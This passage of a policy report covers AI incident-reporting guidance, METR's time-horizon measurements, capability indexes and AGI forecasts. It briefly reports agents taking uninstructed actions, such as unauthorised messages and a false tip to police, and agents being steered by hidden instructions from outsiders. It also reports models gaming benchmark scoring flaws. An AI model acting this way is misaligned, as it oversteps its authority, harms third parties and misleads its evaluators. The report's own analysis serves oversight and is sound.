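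Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October that gives developers a definition of a "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats its actions as instructed. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

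These definitions cover much more than California's law. A control incident need not cause injury or have any effect outside the company, and the examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would therefore probably qualify, while California would count it only if it met the law's narrow test for deception. Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents and can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed.

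Developers would voluntarily share this information with the National Security Agency and CAISSI, the federal testing centre formerly called CAISI, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Where appropriate, they would also tell the public as early as feasible. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company in conflict with the administration might hesitate to send CAISSI a frank account of its failures.

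Hoefer points to a more general obstacle. A good report explains what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read. OpenAI, which California is suing over its agents' behaviour, has an obvious reason to write as little as possible. In November the task force moved from warnings towards incentives. It urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a think-tank newsletter summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The proposal was mainly aimed at companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, such as banks and energy suppliers, so it could bring in reports from victims, who were the first to know in the Hugging Face case.

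*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven choices in setting up an incident reporting system, including who reports, whether near-misses count, how the government enforces the duty to report and what happens after a report. The October guidance settles whether near-misses count and names who receives the reports. Enforcement is still undecided. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force heard at its 12 November meeting that Michael had made progress on national reporting standards, but no mandatory rule appears to have followed by early December. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks and share information about digital threats, is due to expire in December.

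## The pace of progress: METR's time horizon and expert forecasts

Incident reports describe what models have already done, but legislators also have to judge how capable models will be by the time a law takes effect. METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, publishes the best-known measurement of the pace of progress. Forecasters disagree about where the trend leads, and their dates for AI that can do most office work range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

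### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. A colleague who knew the code would probably be faster.

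METR then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, all with results that software can check. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

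According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR's first measurement of GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
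| 40 hours | 9% |

The figures at the ends of this table come only from the formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

The percentages are also averages over different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

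The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

### From minutes to a working week

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The table combines METR's January values with later ones from METR and Anthropic.

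| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty meant to stop the fitted curve from following chance patterns. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The choice of tasks can matter more than such a mistake. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old task set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one.

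The measurements become very uncertain at the top of the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few tasks long enough to be hard for such a model. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set (METR, 2026), and METR relied on estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data, and one more success can move it by many hours. On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

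Longer tasks are expensive to add. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, paying three professionals to each attempt the same 167-hour task would cost about $50,000, and some of them might fail.

METR published its next major update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and probably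 rounded.

One outside analysis suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings may not be as hard as others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve is close to a straight line at greater lengths, so his result doesn't predict a slowdown from here.

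### When a model might complete a month's work

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To grow from 16 hours to 167, the time horizon must increase by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. The date it reaches 167 hours, counting from mid-March 2026, depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months | January 2027 |
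| 4 months (several later estimates) | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 24 months | March 2028 |

The November update gives only a rough check, because the sets of tasks differ and the 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview is a lower limit. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled 1.3 times from 16 hours in under six months, or once every four months and a little more. With a doubling time of 3.6 months from September, it would reach 167 hours in April 2027. If the starting value were off by a factor of 2.3, the date projected with a four-month doubling time would move by about five months either way.

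Laws take about as long to come into effect as the period these projections cover. The next table shows how much the time horizon would grow between the start of a measure and the date it took effect.

| Measure | Start and finish | Months | Growth at a 4-month doubling time | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House testing framework** | Order in June 2026, framework in August | 2 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
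| **California's SB 53** | Bill in January 2025, in effect in January 2026 | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Bill in March 2025, in effect in January 2027 | 22 | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | AI Act proposed in April 2021, rules applied in August 2025 | 52 | 8,000-fold | 170-fold |

A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. That would be before AI time horizons reach a working month only if the doubling time goes back to seven months. A bill that moved at New York's speed would take effect after that point in every case. The European rules for general-purpose models took less than the full 52 months because legislators added them to the draft partway through.

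A model with a time horizon of 167 hours would not be equivalent to an employee working for a month. METR (2026) points out that all of its original tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Nobody has tested how a model with a very long horizon would work with a manager who changes the goal halfway through.

### What a combined index adds

Since METR's tasks are mostly about software, a government needs to know whether other abilities are improving at the same speed. Epoch AI, whose compute and data-centre estimates appeared earlier, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The basic formula is:

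expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The index can therefore rank two models that have no benchmark in common, and it still works when one benchmark becomes too easy, as long as harder ones remain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167.

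The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By a rule of thumb in Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon:

14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months

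OpenAI's figure gives one every 3.7 months. Both results support the faster trends over the seven-month trend. The support is limited because the rule of thumb comes from models METR had already measured, and both methods rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Five points near the top of the scale may represent more or less improvement than five points lower down, so a straight line on the chart doesn't prove that progress is steady. A single number also hides differences that a regulator may care about most, since two models can have the same index score even if one is much better at cyberattacks and the other at mathematics.

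A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead the index, some of its own staff's tasks. None met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The public trend may lag behind progress inside the companies. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

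METR treats the result with caution and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

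The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster in this period. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research.

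The data METR saw included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. A government that follows only the public charts could miss an acceleration while companies keep their newest models unreleased.

### What forecasters expect

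Forecasts differ in who makes them, what they predict and what they assume.

| Forecaster | Method | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting Research Institute** | Survey of an expert panel and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in April and May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
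| **Metaculus** | Open website that combines its users' forecasts, as of July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters |
| **Metaculus** | The same | "First general AI system" | October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters |
| **AI Futures Project** | Small team that combines trends, a model of AI research and its members' judgement, November 2026 | AI that can take over all AI research | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
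| **AI Futures Project** | The same | AI that can automate all office work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |

The first row comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the AI Futures figures come from thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible up to 2030, and doesn't give a date.

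The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. Metaculus's weaker question asks for one system that can do well on a few set tests, including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The stronger question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which an excellent programming system might be unable to do. The AI Futures Project's earliest milestone covers only AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI can't do is enough to delay the date. Most of its panel must also agree that AGI exists.

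The institute's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying 0.8 by one half gives a chance of about 40% before 2050. This result is rough, because the medians of a group don't combine exactly, but the unconditional forecast is clearly later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, so a legislator considering a slowdown should read the forecast as describing what could happen without one.

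The gap is also partly due to timing, because the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus collected their figures before METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median estimate of when AI will be able to take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027, mostly because of that report. thezvi, who also expects fast progress, still puts the chance of this happening in 2027 below 50%.

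Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question on the same day. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. People who doubt this feedback loop have no reason to expect progress faster than the existing trend. In January 2026 METR warned that the AI Futures Project's timelines model was highly sensitive to how quickly the horizon's doubling time would shrink, on which there was little data.

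### How earlier forecasts did

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on some measures. Commenters on tdo's page pointed out that its accelerating curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes by then. The scenario also predicted that models would solve 85% of a set of programming problems by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75%. Naam dates the four-hour mark to Mythos Preview in early 2026, so that forecast was only a few months early. But the scenario's fastest version predicted that models would by now complete tasks that take several months, far longer than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

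Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. If the seven-month doubling trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, the best model in March 2026 would have had a horizon of 3.6 hours. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how much AI speeds up AI research, expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had given benchmark trends only about a 4% chance of accelerating as much as they did.

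The broader expert panel may have the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) describes a longer pattern of models reaching human scores on new benchmarks much sooner than people expected. Official assessments fell behind too. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they had to add interim updates to the *International AI Safety Report*. In the nine months after the first report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%.

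Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI scores on well-defined tests, while the clearest overestimates came from assuming that growth would accelerate early. These records are little help in judging forecasts of AI replacing whole occupations, because none of the dates they predict has arrived.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The most common objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people widely share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers, which it was never designed to show. METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the quality of the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

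METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The study in which original authors rejected two AI-written papers also suggests that AI does poorly at this kind of work. Its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

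Naam gives the best numbers on the sceptical side. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times his estimate for OpenAI. Some of this gap was expected, since an expert who knew the project would finish METR's two-hour tasks much faster, but he thinks it is too large for that alone to explain.

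He also argues that the real horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's own data are more mixed. The first two rows below come from the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The other two come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through those rows, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the ranges.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
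|---|---|---|
| **Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours** | 23% | 46% |
| **Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours** | 13% | 35% |
| **Implied 50% horizon** | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| **Implied 80% horizon** | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so the data give some support to both optimists and sceptics. The calculation is rough because it uses only four percentages and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range. Employees may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

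METR says the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar on its own tasks. The success rate a government should use depends on the decision. A criminal who can tell at once whether an attack has worked may accept a model that fails half the time, and breaking into a computer is the kind of task that benchmarks measure well. A hospital that wants to let a model change patients' records needs a success rate far above 80%. Officials who worry about AI taking over AI research should give more weight to success on real tasks and to judgement, where the models are still weak.

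Cost is a further reason for caution, because a time horizon doesn't measure how much a success costs. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 a day. The Russian report on OpenAI's data also puts agent work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an hour of agent work costs about $53. That is cheap compared with a skilled engineer, unless people have to redo much of the work. Prices for a given ability have fallen quickly, as the British institute's cyber tests showed, so cost is more likely to delay the wide use of a new ability than to prevent it.

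### Indicators that trigger a review

Officials can agree in advance on a measurement and on what happens when it reaches a certain level, without deciding which forecaster is right. People who expect powerful AI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can both accept such a rule, since each side expects the results to prove it right.

OpenAI already argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November report that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold already. According to Naam, the company says it will soon reach a point where AI doubles its pace of progress. The wording of such a threshold matters, so a government would need an exact definition and someone outside the company to apply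 it.

No single indicator is enough.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **50% time horizon of public models** | METR or a government institute | Unreleased models, and growth beyond the longest tasks |
| **Capability index that includes unreleased models** | The developer, with an outside auditor | Dangerous skills that the average hides |
| **80% success on real research tasks** | The developer, from its own logs | Changes in which tasks employees hand over |
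| **Quality of open-ended research, judged by experts** | Independent researchers | Rapid change, because each test takes weeks |

The trigger also has to come early enough for the government to act:

trigger level = level of concern ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in force before models reach a horizon of 167 hours. This figure is only an example, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. The lead time is how long the government needs from the trigger until the safeguards apply.

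| Doubling time | Trigger with a lead time of 12 months | Trigger with a lead time of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 hours | 104 hours |
| 4 months | 21 hours | 118 hours |
| 7 months | 51 hours | 137 hours |

If the government needs a year's lead time, the disagreement about the pace matters a great deal. Assuming GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the government is already late under the faster trends but still has some time under the slowest. If it needs only two months, the three trigger levels are close together and Astra hasn't reached any of them. A legislature can shorten the lead time by passing the safeguards now and making their start date depend on a review. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary review, which does much less harm than a mistaken ban on a product.

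Measurement delays also add to the lead time a government needs. METR takes at least one or two weeks to test a model and often publishes the result much later. By early October 2026, its public chart had not been updated for five months. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown 2.4-fold in that time. A government that relies on a five-month-old chart and has a plan that takes two months to carry out would in practice need seven months of lead time.
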